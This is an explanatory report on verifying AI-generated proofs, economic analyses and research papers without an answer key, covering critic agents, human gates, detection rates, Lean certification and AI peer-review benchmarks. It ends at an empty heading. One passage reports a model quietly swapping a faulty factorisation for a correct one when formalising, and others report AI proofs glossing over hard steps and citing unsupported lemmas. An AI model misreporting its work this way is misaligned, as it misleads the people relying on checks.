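# Checking AI outputs that no machine can certify: generators, critics and human gates

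## Tasks whose outputs no machine can certify

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write computer programs, mathematical proofs, statistical analyses and economic models. A computer can pass or fail some of these outputs within seconds, by running a program against a set of tests or comparing an answer with an answer key. No such procedure exists for the rest. A common substitute is a pipeline in which one AI agent (an LLM that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a code editor) produces the work, other agents look for errors in it, and a person decides whether to release it.

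Software engineers met the same difficulty long before LLMs. They use the term *test oracle* for a mechanism that automatically decides whether a program's output is correct. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes the oracle problem: many systems have no easy oracle, so the only way to check an output is to redo the system's work. AI developers make a similar distinction when they train models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists domains where a program can mark a model's answers during training: code with unit tests, formal logic with proof checkers, and games with a winner. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation from such domains because they have no ground-truth answers to check against. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI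 researcher Wei proposes a law that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which would mean that models improve slowest on the work that is hardest to check.

### The correctness signal

A *correctness signal* is a machine-readable result that shows whether an output is right. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a pipeline for economic theory, and in *pAI-Econ-claude* they describe their problem as the lack of a "cheap, task-complete, machine-readable correctness signal".

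*Cheap* means that the check takes little money and time compared with producing the output. Wei's example of a task without a cheap check is dietary advice. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but learning whether it benefits a population would take years. *Machine-readable* means that software can act on the result without a person's help. Wei points out that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website works properly, so that check is cheap, but it isn't machine-readable because a person still has to look at the pages.

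A signal is *task-complete* if it covers everything that must be right in the output. A check on search questions can have the other two properties and lack this one. Developers often score a model's answer by the words it shares with a reference answer (the F1 score). A computer does this instantly, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that F1 also rewards answers that pick out the wrong stretch of text. A test like this, which settles only one component of an output, is a *partial check*. Unit tests are often partial too, since a program can pass them without being correct.

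Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked within seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check correlates tightly with real quality, and solutions can be ranked. He had training in mind, and the list does not require the check to be complete. Someone deciding about a single report needs a complete check, because a check can correlate well with quality across thousands of training problems and still miss the one claim on which that report depends.

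### One report, and what software can settle in it

Suppose a state raises its minimum wage from $12 to $15, and an official asks an AI agent how the rise affected employment. The agent downloads payroll data and compares restaurant jobs in the state with those in three neighbouring states. It finds that the state has fallen 2 percent behind after a year, attributes the gap to the wage rise, and advises against another one.

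Software can recompute the percentages, rerun the agent's code on a clean machine to get the 2 percent again, and confirm that every paper in the bibliography exists. These checks don't show whether the neighbours were a sound comparison. If their restaurant trade was already growing faster before the wage rise, the gap would have opened anyway, and the code would still run without errors. Software also can't establish that the rise alone caused the gap. It is even less able to certify the advice, which depends on how the official weighs lost jobs against higher pay for the people who keep theirs.

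Economists are having this argument about California, which raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour in April 2024. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimates that the policy raised fast-food wages by about 7 percent. Using a conventional comparison with other places, he estimates an employment elasticity of −0.19, meaning that employment falls by 0.19 percent for each 1 percent rise in the wage. When he reweights the comparison group so that its earlier path matches California's, the elasticity shrinks to −0.04. For a 7 percent wage rise, these two estimates imply job losses of about 1.3 percent and 0.3 percent. His 32 specifications range from −0.29 to +0.26, so it is uncertain whether employment fell or rose.

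*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two official data sources. Its median estimates of the loss after one year are 3 percent in one source and 1.5 percent in the other. After two years, they are about 3.5 percent in both. A computer could reproduce every figure in both papers without settling their disagreement. More data may not settle it either. The economist Michael Reich told Fortune (2026) that other policy changes could confound later estimates. The magazine's example is a 3.1 percent drop in California's private-sector employment after the federal government stepped up immigration enforcement.

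AI agents show the same spread. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and had a second AI audit every run for methodological failures. Across three datasets, the auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67 percent). For the hypothesis that people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their policy views, even the runs that passed disagreed about the direction of the effect. The audit removed runs with failures such as invented results or the wrong quantity, but differences between defensible choices remained.

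In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one fund, and a single methodological choice could account for nearly all the variance between their estimates. The estimates moved much closer together after the agents read the five top-rated reports. The paper stresses that many empirical questions have no uniquely best specification, so this convergence is weak evidence that the estimates moved towards the truth. For such work, an analysis should be called faulty only if it makes a choice that nobody could defend or claims more than its method supports, not simply because it differs from a presumed right answer.

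### A proof, a forecast and a score

Whether a machine can certify a proof depends on how the proof is written. A proof checker can reliably verify a formal proof, because every step is in a language it can read. But mathematicians and LLMs mostly write proofs in ordinary language, and people who know the field have to judge those.

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, then judged it incorrect within a week, after the official commentary and analysis by others. For the project's second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 expert referees to review 39 AI solutions, with at least two referees on each (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The referees repeatedly found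 solutions that treated routine steps carefully and glossed over the hardest ones. One submission relied on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work. Software that only confirms that citations exist would have accepted its bibliography, but the cited works did not seem to contain the lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it.

An ordinary-language proof is not machine-readable, and checking it takes a lot of human work. In the October 2026 round, First Proof (2026) brought thirty reviewers together for two days to grade solutions from five systems. One of these systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced its ten solutions for $36.

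A forecast that resolves in five years has no correctness signal when someone must decide whether to rely on it. On the day it resolves, a computer can easily mark it against a published statistic, which settles a plain yes-or-no prediction, but the time a check takes has to include the five-year wait. Probabilities are harder to check even then. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance and it does not happen, that one outcome is little evidence that 70 percent was the wrong number.

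An AI judge is an LLM that reads an output and returns a score. The score is based on another model's reading of the output, whereas a proof checker's pass is based on the rules of logic. The score still looks like a correctness signal because it is easy to obtain and software can sort by it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) sorts oracles by the source of their authority because two that look identical can have different bases.

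*SnapJudge* (2026) measures, on a small sample, how well such a reading detects flawed proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated the severity of the flaws in 17 proofs where peer reviewers had pointed out an error and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. A flawed proof got a higher severity score than a sound one with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for chance. The score is informative, but it fails to pick out the flawed proof in roughly one pair in five, so it cannot show that any particular proof is right.

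### Generator, critic and gate

Without a correctness signal, a person or machine that can make mistakes has to check the output. The pipelines in this report have three parts. The *generator* is the AI agent that produces the draft, proof, model or analysis. A *critic* is an AI agent that looks for errors in the output and reports them; an AI judge is one kind of critic. A *gate* is a point where work stops until a person or machine decides whether to release it, return it or reject it. At a *human gate*, a person decides. Returning work to an earlier stage is called a *loopback*.

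Zhu and colleagues divide the work this way. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (Dawid, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already placed human checkpoints in a workflow of specialised agents. In the minimum-wage example, the generator writes the report, a critic objects that the neighbours' restaurants were already growing faster, and the official at the gate decides whether to send the report back for a new comparison group.

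Four terms describe how well checking works. The *base error rate*, q, is the share of outputs that contain a material error before any check. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of faulty outputs that a checker flags. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of sound outputs that the checker flags. An *escape* is an error that passes every check and reaches the user.

Suppose a generator writes 100 drafts, 30 of them faulty, and one critic checks them all. With a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the critic flags 18 of the 30 faulty drafts and 14 of the 70 sound ones.

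| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Critic passes | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 32 flags, 18 are right, or 56 percent. Of the 68 drafts that pass, 12 are wrong, or 18 percent. If only those 68 go out, the user's risk on any one draft has dropped from 30 percent to 18. In general:

- share of flags that are right = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)
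- share of passed drafts that are wrong = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

The second quantity is lower than q only when d is greater than f. A critic that flags 60 percent of sound outputs and 60 percent of faulty ones leaves the risk at 30 percent, however many objections it writes.

Both quantities also depend on q. With a better generator that produces 10 faulty drafts in 100, only a quarter of the same critic's flags are right, and about 5 percent of the drafts it passes are wrong. If 80 drafts in 100 are faulty, 92 percent of its flags are right, but two-thirds of the drafts it passes are wrong. Fault rates that high do occur. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 AI proofs from First Proof's second round, 13 of which contain errors according to the referees' reports, though this is a selected sample on research problems. The count also depends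 on which errors are considered material. Abouzaid and colleagues told their referees to treat an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

The share of an AI judge's flags that are correct does not show how many errors it missed. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and confirmed errors in 26, so about 90 percent of the flags were right. The other three were false alarms, in which the judge had compared the proofs with a fuller human one and objected to a missing case that the statement did not require. Measuring the detection rate d requires knowing which outputs were faulty, and for these tasks no machine can supply that information. Experimenters can pay experts to read every output, or they can plant errors by a mechanical rule. *The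 Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* points out that each item altered this way carries its own oracle. However, experts miss some errors, and planted errors may be easier to find than those a generator makes by itself.

The table also shows a limit on what a person can do at the gate. Someone who reads only the 32 flagged drafts can release the 14 sound ones and send back the 18 faulty ones, but will not see the 12 faulty drafts that the critic passed. Finding those requires a second critic or a full reading of all 68 passed drafts. Each added check therefore has to be judged by the errors it removes, the computing and expert time it uses, and how long it delays sound work. First Proof's October figures give some idea of the computing cost. ProofCouncil, a program that makes many calls to GPT-6 Astra, solved 9 of the 10 problems for $1,888, while Astra by itself solved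 7 for $36.

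## Checking the parts that can be checked

The official who receives the minimum-wage report has to judge whether the neighbouring states were a fair comparison. Time spent recomputing percentages or looking up citations leaves less time for that judgement. Designers therefore split an output into components and build a test for each component that can be checked automatically, leaving the rest to critics and people.

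### The case for building tests first

The argument for building tests before adding reviewers is that errors escape where nothing tests them, and many parts of an output can be made testable with some work. Once built, a test can run on every later draft at almost no cost, whereas a reviewer costs money each time and sometimes objects to sound work.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 drafts are faulty, and the critic flags 60 percent of the faulty drafts and 20 percent of the sound ones. Suppose 18 of the faults are in figures, code or citations, where software catches all of them, and the other 12 are in the comparison group or the causal claim. After the software tests, the critic misses 40 percent of those 12, so 4.8 faulty drafts escape on average, and it flags 14 sound drafts. Replacing the tests with a second, equally good critic would also let 4.8 faulty drafts escape on average (30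 × 0.4 × 0.4) if the two critics err independently, but together they would flag about 25 sound drafts.

This advantage shrinks if the critic already catches the errors that software can find. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the faults in figures, code and citations but only 30 percent of the others, which is still 60 percent overall. Then tests plus one critic miss 8.4 faulty drafts, while two critics miss only 6.6. Tests help most when they catch errors that reviewers tend to miss.

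### Fixed code and traced claims

An LLM that works through a dataset in conversation can misread a column or write down a figure that no calculation produced. A fixed program can instead download the payroll data, select the restaurants, calculate the gap and copy the result into the report. The agent chooses inputs such as the states and the dates, but never types a result. This is called *deterministic computation* because the same data and inputs always give the same output.

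A program that mistakenly leaves out part-time workers will do so every time it runs. Designers can catch some such faults by running the code on invented data with a known answer. If they build a 2 percent fall in employment into the data and the program reports a 5 percent fall, the program is wrong.

Fixed code can also turn part of a judgement into a calculation. A program can compare restaurant growth in the two groups of states before the wage rise, and stop the report if the rates differ by more than a set amount. Similar growth before the rise doesn't guarantee similar growth afterwards, so the official must still make a judgement, but a narrower one. Only experiments on whole pipelines can measure how much fixed code improves finished work.

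Claim tracing applies the same idea to text. For each factual claim, the agent records a source and the exact passage it relies on. Software can confirm that the source exists and contains the passage. Someone still has to read the passage to see whether it supports the claim, and the source may be wrong.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a citation that would have passed the automatic part of this check. Rethlas, a proof-writing agent, must quote in full every outside theorem it uses. One proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and the agent cited a survey article instead of reproducing the book's text. The survey's theorem was real, and its proof referred to the book, but the theorem as stated lacked the assertion that the new proof required. A reader could have seen the gap by comparing the quoted theorem with the step that relied on it.

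In that case the book did contain the missing assertion. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a worse version, in which models cite a real result and present it as stronger than it is.

### Searching for counterexamples

A single counterexample disproves a general claim, and a computer can try many cases. Suppose an agent claims that a minimum wage always reduces employment in its economic model. A program can solve the model for thousands of parameter values and look for an exception.

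A minimum wage can raise employment if the model includes a dominant employer that must raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker. Suppose it must pay a wage of L dollars to attract L workers, and the last of them adds 24 − L dollars of revenue. Its wage bill is L², so an extra worker costs about 2L dollars. It stops hiring where 2L = 24 − L, which gives 8 workers at $8. Under a minimum wage of $10, the first ten workers cost $10 each and the tenth adds $14, so the employer hires ten. Employment rises from 8 to 10, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

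AI systems have found counterexamples to much harder claims. The Jacobian conjecture held that a map built from polynomials never sends two points to the same place if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. According to Liu, others verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. Checking was quick because the answer was an explicit formula. The counterexample did not settle the two-dimensional case, which matters most to experts.

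A search that finds no counterexample is much weaker evidence than one that does. If a claim fails for 1 percent of parameter values, 300 random draws will miss every failure with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If it fails only at a few isolated values, random draws will almost certainly miss them.

Numerical agreement has a similar limit. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can test. Where the answer is an exact formula for a known number, the program compares the two to as many as 20 digits. Wang and colleagues describe a matching formula as a high-confidence conjecture, because agreement to 20 digits doesn't prove equality.

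Such programs are also easy to get wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that another benchmark of open problems dropped two problems in July 2026 because its checking programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

### Independent replication

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) distinguishes between rebuilding a finished result, rerunning the process that produced it, and independently reconstructing the argument. For the minimum-wage report, rebuilding means running the saved code again, which exposes figures that don't match the code's output. Rerunning the agent from the same instructions shows how much its answer varies between attempts. An economist who reconstructs the estimate from the raw data, without seeing the agent's code, can find programming errors that the other two checks would repeat. But if that economist also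 picks the three neighbouring states, the two estimates can agree and share a fault.

Outsiders need access to the model to rerun the process that produced a proof, but mathematicians can check the proof without it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in its October 2026 release came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat such claims about how the papers were produced as unverified until others can replicate them with the model.

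### What a formal proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks the proofs. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in its statement, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. A human then needs to check only that the statement means what it should.

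*FrontierMath Erdős* used a program to check proofs, so nobody had to referee them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with up to $300 and 72 hours per problem. The checking program, Comparator, holds a trusted copy of each statement and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three and passes Lean's kernel in a fresh run. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or two problems, and the other four systems scored zero.

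The largest demonstration so far came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Software confirmed the last three. To confirm that the statement is correct, the communities relied on a definition that experts had examined carefully and that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

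After the Lean community certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

A certificate also doesn't show that a result is original. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, all with Lean certificates, according to Liu. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

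### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Formal proof was optional in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026. An unreleased model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI said some of the unformalised results could contain issues and promised to fix them quickly.

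OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught it. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the base error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 closely within days. Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

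The readers most able to find those errors have little time to look for them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University said in the same article that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Referees would then not have had to check whether those theorems were true, and the other manuscripts would have waited for human reading.

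The two projects tested different models on different problems, so two solutions out of 68 and 372 families from 4,000 problems are not comparable success rates. The results do show the drawbacks of requiring proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom can include only problems they can state with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, often because Mathlib lacks a standard result that the argument needs. The scores in their project may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability. OpenAI could publish results that its model had not managed to formalise, but mathematicians now have to check them by hand.

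### When the formal version says something else

A correct Lean proof can accompany a wrong proof in prose. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change. Lean accepted this valid proof of a true theorem, but the argument that the user wanted checked was still wrong.

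Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in published work. OpenAI's September 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, contains an estimate that needs control of four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code gives no assurance about the paper's estimate, but they don't claim that the estimate is false. They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

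How much this gap matters depends on what the user needs. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof once experts have approved the statement. But to reuse a lemma or a method from the paper, they also need the prose to be right, so referees have to check it.

Approving the statement can itself be difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem that used the word "density" without saying which kind. An earlier AI agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the claim remains open for a third. For their own benchmark, they took 50 statements from a public library and produced the other 18 with an automatic translation pipeline. Bloom then reviewed each of those 18 by hand. In economics, the equivalent step is often harder. An official who asks whether the wage rise "hurt workers" could mean jobs, hours or total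 pay, so a program that measures jobs perfectly may not measure what the official meant.

### Written rubrics

Where neither code nor formal logic applies, designers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a grader marks one at a time. The criteria for the minimum-wage report might be that it names its data source, gives a margin of error, justifies the comparison group and discusses other policies that changed at the same time. A rubric makes grades easier to compare and shows the author where the report lost points. Software can mark some criteria, such as whether the report gives a margin of error. A person or an AI critic has to mark the rest, and can get any of them wrong.

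Adding up the points can also rank a badly flawed report above a better one. On a rubric with ten items worth ten points each, a report whose only fault is an indefensible comparison group scores 90, while a report with a sound comparison that omits its data source, its margin of error and one policy change scores 70. The official would do better with the second report, because its author can fill the gaps in an afternoon. Designers can avoid this by making a defensible comparison group a condition for passing, but then they have to know in advance which faults are fatal, and a rubric has no item for a fault its designers did not foresee.

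In the second round of First Proof, referees judged correctness, novelty, exposition and citation accuracy as separate criteria. They could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Adamczewski and Bloom say this gave more nuanced verdicts than pass or fail, but note that the judgements are subjective and that referees must repeat the work for every new system.

A developer can test whether rubric scores track expert judgement by having experts rank a sample of reports without seeing the scores, then counting how often the scores put two reports in the same order as the experts did. A report with a fatal flaw can still score highly even when the two orders agree closely across the sample, so the developer should also check how many of the reports that experts rejected scored above the pass mark.

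Passed tests and high scores can also make the rest of an output look safer than it is. In the example with 30 faulty drafts in 100, tests that catch 18 of them leave 12 faulty drafts among the 82 that pass, a risk of 15 percent. If all 30 faults had been in the comparison group or the causal claim, every draft would have passed and the risk would still be 30 percent. An official who sees one draft that passed every test can't tell which risk applies. The pipeline can help by listing, next to the passes, the components that no test covers, starting with the choice of comparison states.

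## What an AI critic can establish without an answer key

A critic can examine questions in the minimum-wage report that software cannot settle, such as the choice of comparison states. It may reply that restaurant jobs in two of the three neighbouring states were already growing faster before the wage rise, which the official can check against the figures. If it replies that it found no problems, the official has nothing to look up and must decide how much to trust the reply.

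### Diagnosis and certification

A *diagnosis* is a finding of either a particular fault or no fault among those the critic looked for. A *certification* is a statement that the output is right.

In the economics pipeline that Zhu and colleagues built, the AI critics may only diagnose problems. Each of the nine checks tests for one kind of failure, such as a gap in a proof or a standard model under a new name, and returns PASS or REFRAME. A REFRAME verdict includes a reason, a severity, the stage the work should return to, and whether the researcher may override it. PASS means only that the critic did not detect that kind of failure.

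Nine passes therefore mean that nine searches found no problems. In one test, on education and China's household registration system, several checks flagged risky assumptions, but the finished manuscript still contained an inconsistent policy threshold and a welfare claim that lacked the conditions it needed. Outside reviewers found both.

### Five ways to look for an error

How much of an objection a reader can verify depends on how the critic arrived at it. The simplest method is *rereading*, in which a model receives the whole document in one prompt and looks for errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains that long proofs are a problem for this method, because checking one can take more written-out reasoning than fits in a single model call. Its system, PAT, splits a paper into segments, spends more computing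 time on the harder ones and merges the findings.

In a *checklist review*, the critic works through a list of specified questions. One example is OpenAIReview, an open-source program that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares with several rivals. It reads a paper one passage at a time, checking for formula errors, inconsistent notation, overstated claims and methods too vague to reproduce. It also keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims, so it can detect when a symbol changes meaning several sections later. A checklist for the minimum-wage report could ask whether the neighbouring states had the same trend before the rise. But the critic may never consider immigration enforcement if nobody put it on the list.

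*Fresh re-derivation* means the critic works out the result for itself and compares answers. One draft in Zhu and colleagues' tests claimed that simpler nutrition labels benefit every informed consumer who switches products. A critic derived the result again and found the claim false. The researcher sent the draft back, and the result in the new version depends on how much effort it takes consumers to attend to labels. When two derivations disagree, at least one is wrong, but someone still has to find out which.

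A *counterexample search* can spare the reader that work. A single call to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces, an abstract setting for studying functions. PAT, running on the same model, constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A mathematician can check the counterexample without trusting PAT.

Designers can also give a critic an *opposing role*. In Zhu and colleagues' pipeline, three agents propose an economic mechanism, a way to write it down and a place for it in the literature, and a sceptic attacks all three proposals. Zhu and colleagues pass the sceptic's objections to the researcher unresolved, because letting the agents settle them among themselves would amount to certification by majority. An agent told to attack will also object to sound work, so an objection alone is weak evidence of a fault.

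A valid counterexample proves that a claim is false. Outside formal proof, a critic has no comparable way to show that a claim is true.

### How much a pass is worth

Zhu and colleagues argue against certificates because every critic in their pipeline is itself a language model, prone to the failures it looks for. If such a critic could issue certificates, the risk of a confident mistake would move from the generator to the critic, and the mistake would be harder to see because the result would appear verified.

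An obvious objection is that human referees have no answer key either, yet journals publish on their advice. A checker also doesn't have to be infallible to be informative. If someone has measured how often a critic catches faults and how often it flags sound work, its silence is evidence. The earlier formula for the risk in passed drafts shows how strong that evidence is, and it is simplest in odds:

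odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

In the earlier example of 100 drafts, the odds that a draft is faulty start at 30 to 70. A pass from the critic halves them, which lowers the risk from 30 percent to 18. That helps, but if the official wants the risk to be no more than 1 percent before relying on a report without further checks, the odds must fall to 1 to 99, so the critic can miss only about 2 percent of faulty drafts. The table gives the detection rate required for this and two looser standards, with the false-alarm rate still at 20 percent.

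| Acceptable risk after a pass | If 30% of drafts are faulty | If 10% of drafts are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | no check needed |
| 5% | 90% | 62% |
| 1% | 98% | 93% |

Reducing false alarms barely helps. Even with none, the critic would still have to catch 97.6 percent of faults to lower the risk of a fault in an accepted output from 30 percent to 1 percent.

Someone would also have to show that the critic is this good. Even if it catches every fault, the test needs about 150 faulty drafts to make luck an unlikely explanation, because a critic that catches 98 percent of faults on average would catch all of 149 only 5 percent of the time. The drafts must contain the kinds of error that this generator makes, and experts must already know that they are faulty. A proof checker doesn't need this testing, because its pass is just as reliable when the generator is usually wrong.

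The objection is right that a pass should change the official's view somewhat. It also suggests that certification, outside formal proof, means reaching an agreed level of risk. A critic with a long enough record on one kind of work could in principle reach that level. Human approval doesn't provide certainty either. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait after publication makes sense only if referees' approval leaves some doubt.

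### Detection rates on planted errors

Most researchers measure detection by planting errors in good papers and counting how many the critics find. No rate measured so far comes near 98 percent.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types that ranged from statistics to causal inference. His first set proved too easy for the models, so he made a harder one by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. On the harder set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because different models miss different errors.

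The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration (filing a public plan before a study) and its assurance that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these statements, the authors could have tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. No system raised this possibility. A critic can find a contradiction by comparing two parts of a text, but finding an omission requires knowledge of what should have been there. The minimum-wage report might have the same kind of omission if the agent tried five groups of comparison states and mentioned only one.

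GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run that caught 71 errors. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, and some may describe real problems in the original papers. His test therefore gives no false-alarm rate.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured how often a checker built on GPT-5 was right when it flagged a mistake and how many known mistakes it caught, using different papers for each test. The checker looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second call to the model tries to remove false alarms. The researchers checked all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, giving a precision, or share of flags that are right, of 83.2 percent. To measure detection, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker caught 60.0 percent,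 averaged over three runs. It did best on formulas, at 66.7 percent, and worst on cross-references, at 53.8 percent.

These figures don't give a false-alarm rate for sound papers either. The researchers chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already reported a potentially serious mistake, so a sound paper had little chance of being included.

Nguyen and colleagues compared methods of review across eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8 percent of planted errors when it reread each paper with a single prompt, and 71.6 percent when it worked inside OpenAIReview. The checklist and running summary helped most with errors in the prose. Detection of flawed experiments and analyses, such as reversed causality, rose from 67.0 to 85.2 percent, while detection of small changes to symbols and numbers rose only from 45.8 to 47.3 percent. The choice of model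 mattered more than the method, since Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught only 33.0 percent of planted errors inside OpenAIReview.

Extra structure can also lower a critic's score. The tools Reviewer3 and "coarse" caught fewer planted errors than most models did with a single prompt. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because both tools report only their five to ten highest-ranked comments. An official might prefer such a short list, but the lack of a comment on a particular point is then even weaker evidence that the point is sound.

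### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest use of AI critics on real work took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed papers in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, at a cost of less than a dollar each. The organisers asked for diagnoses and left certification to people. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer.

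GPT-5 wrote each review in stages. It separately examined the paper's story (its problem and central claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to test calculations. It then compiled a draft review, checked it for unsupported claims, and revised it.

Authors and committee members gave 5,834 survey responses about AI and human reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also rated AI reviews as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to make technical errors (by 0.22). Of the committee members who answered about the AI reviews, 47 percent agreed that the review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent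 said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

The survey was voluntary and measured opinion, not how many errors the reviews caught. To measure detection, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS. An AI model introduced 783 flaws into 120 papers from the previous year's conference, each flaw in its own copy. A single prompt caught 42.9 percent of the flaws, and the full system caught 63.9 percent. The system found 76 percent of the flaws in correctness but only 45 percent of those in significance, such as a claim to novelty that earlier work undermines. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53 percent, but the system dropped some of its findings when it compiled the final review. A person who read only that review could not know that an earlier stage had found those flaws.

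### Planted errors and real ones

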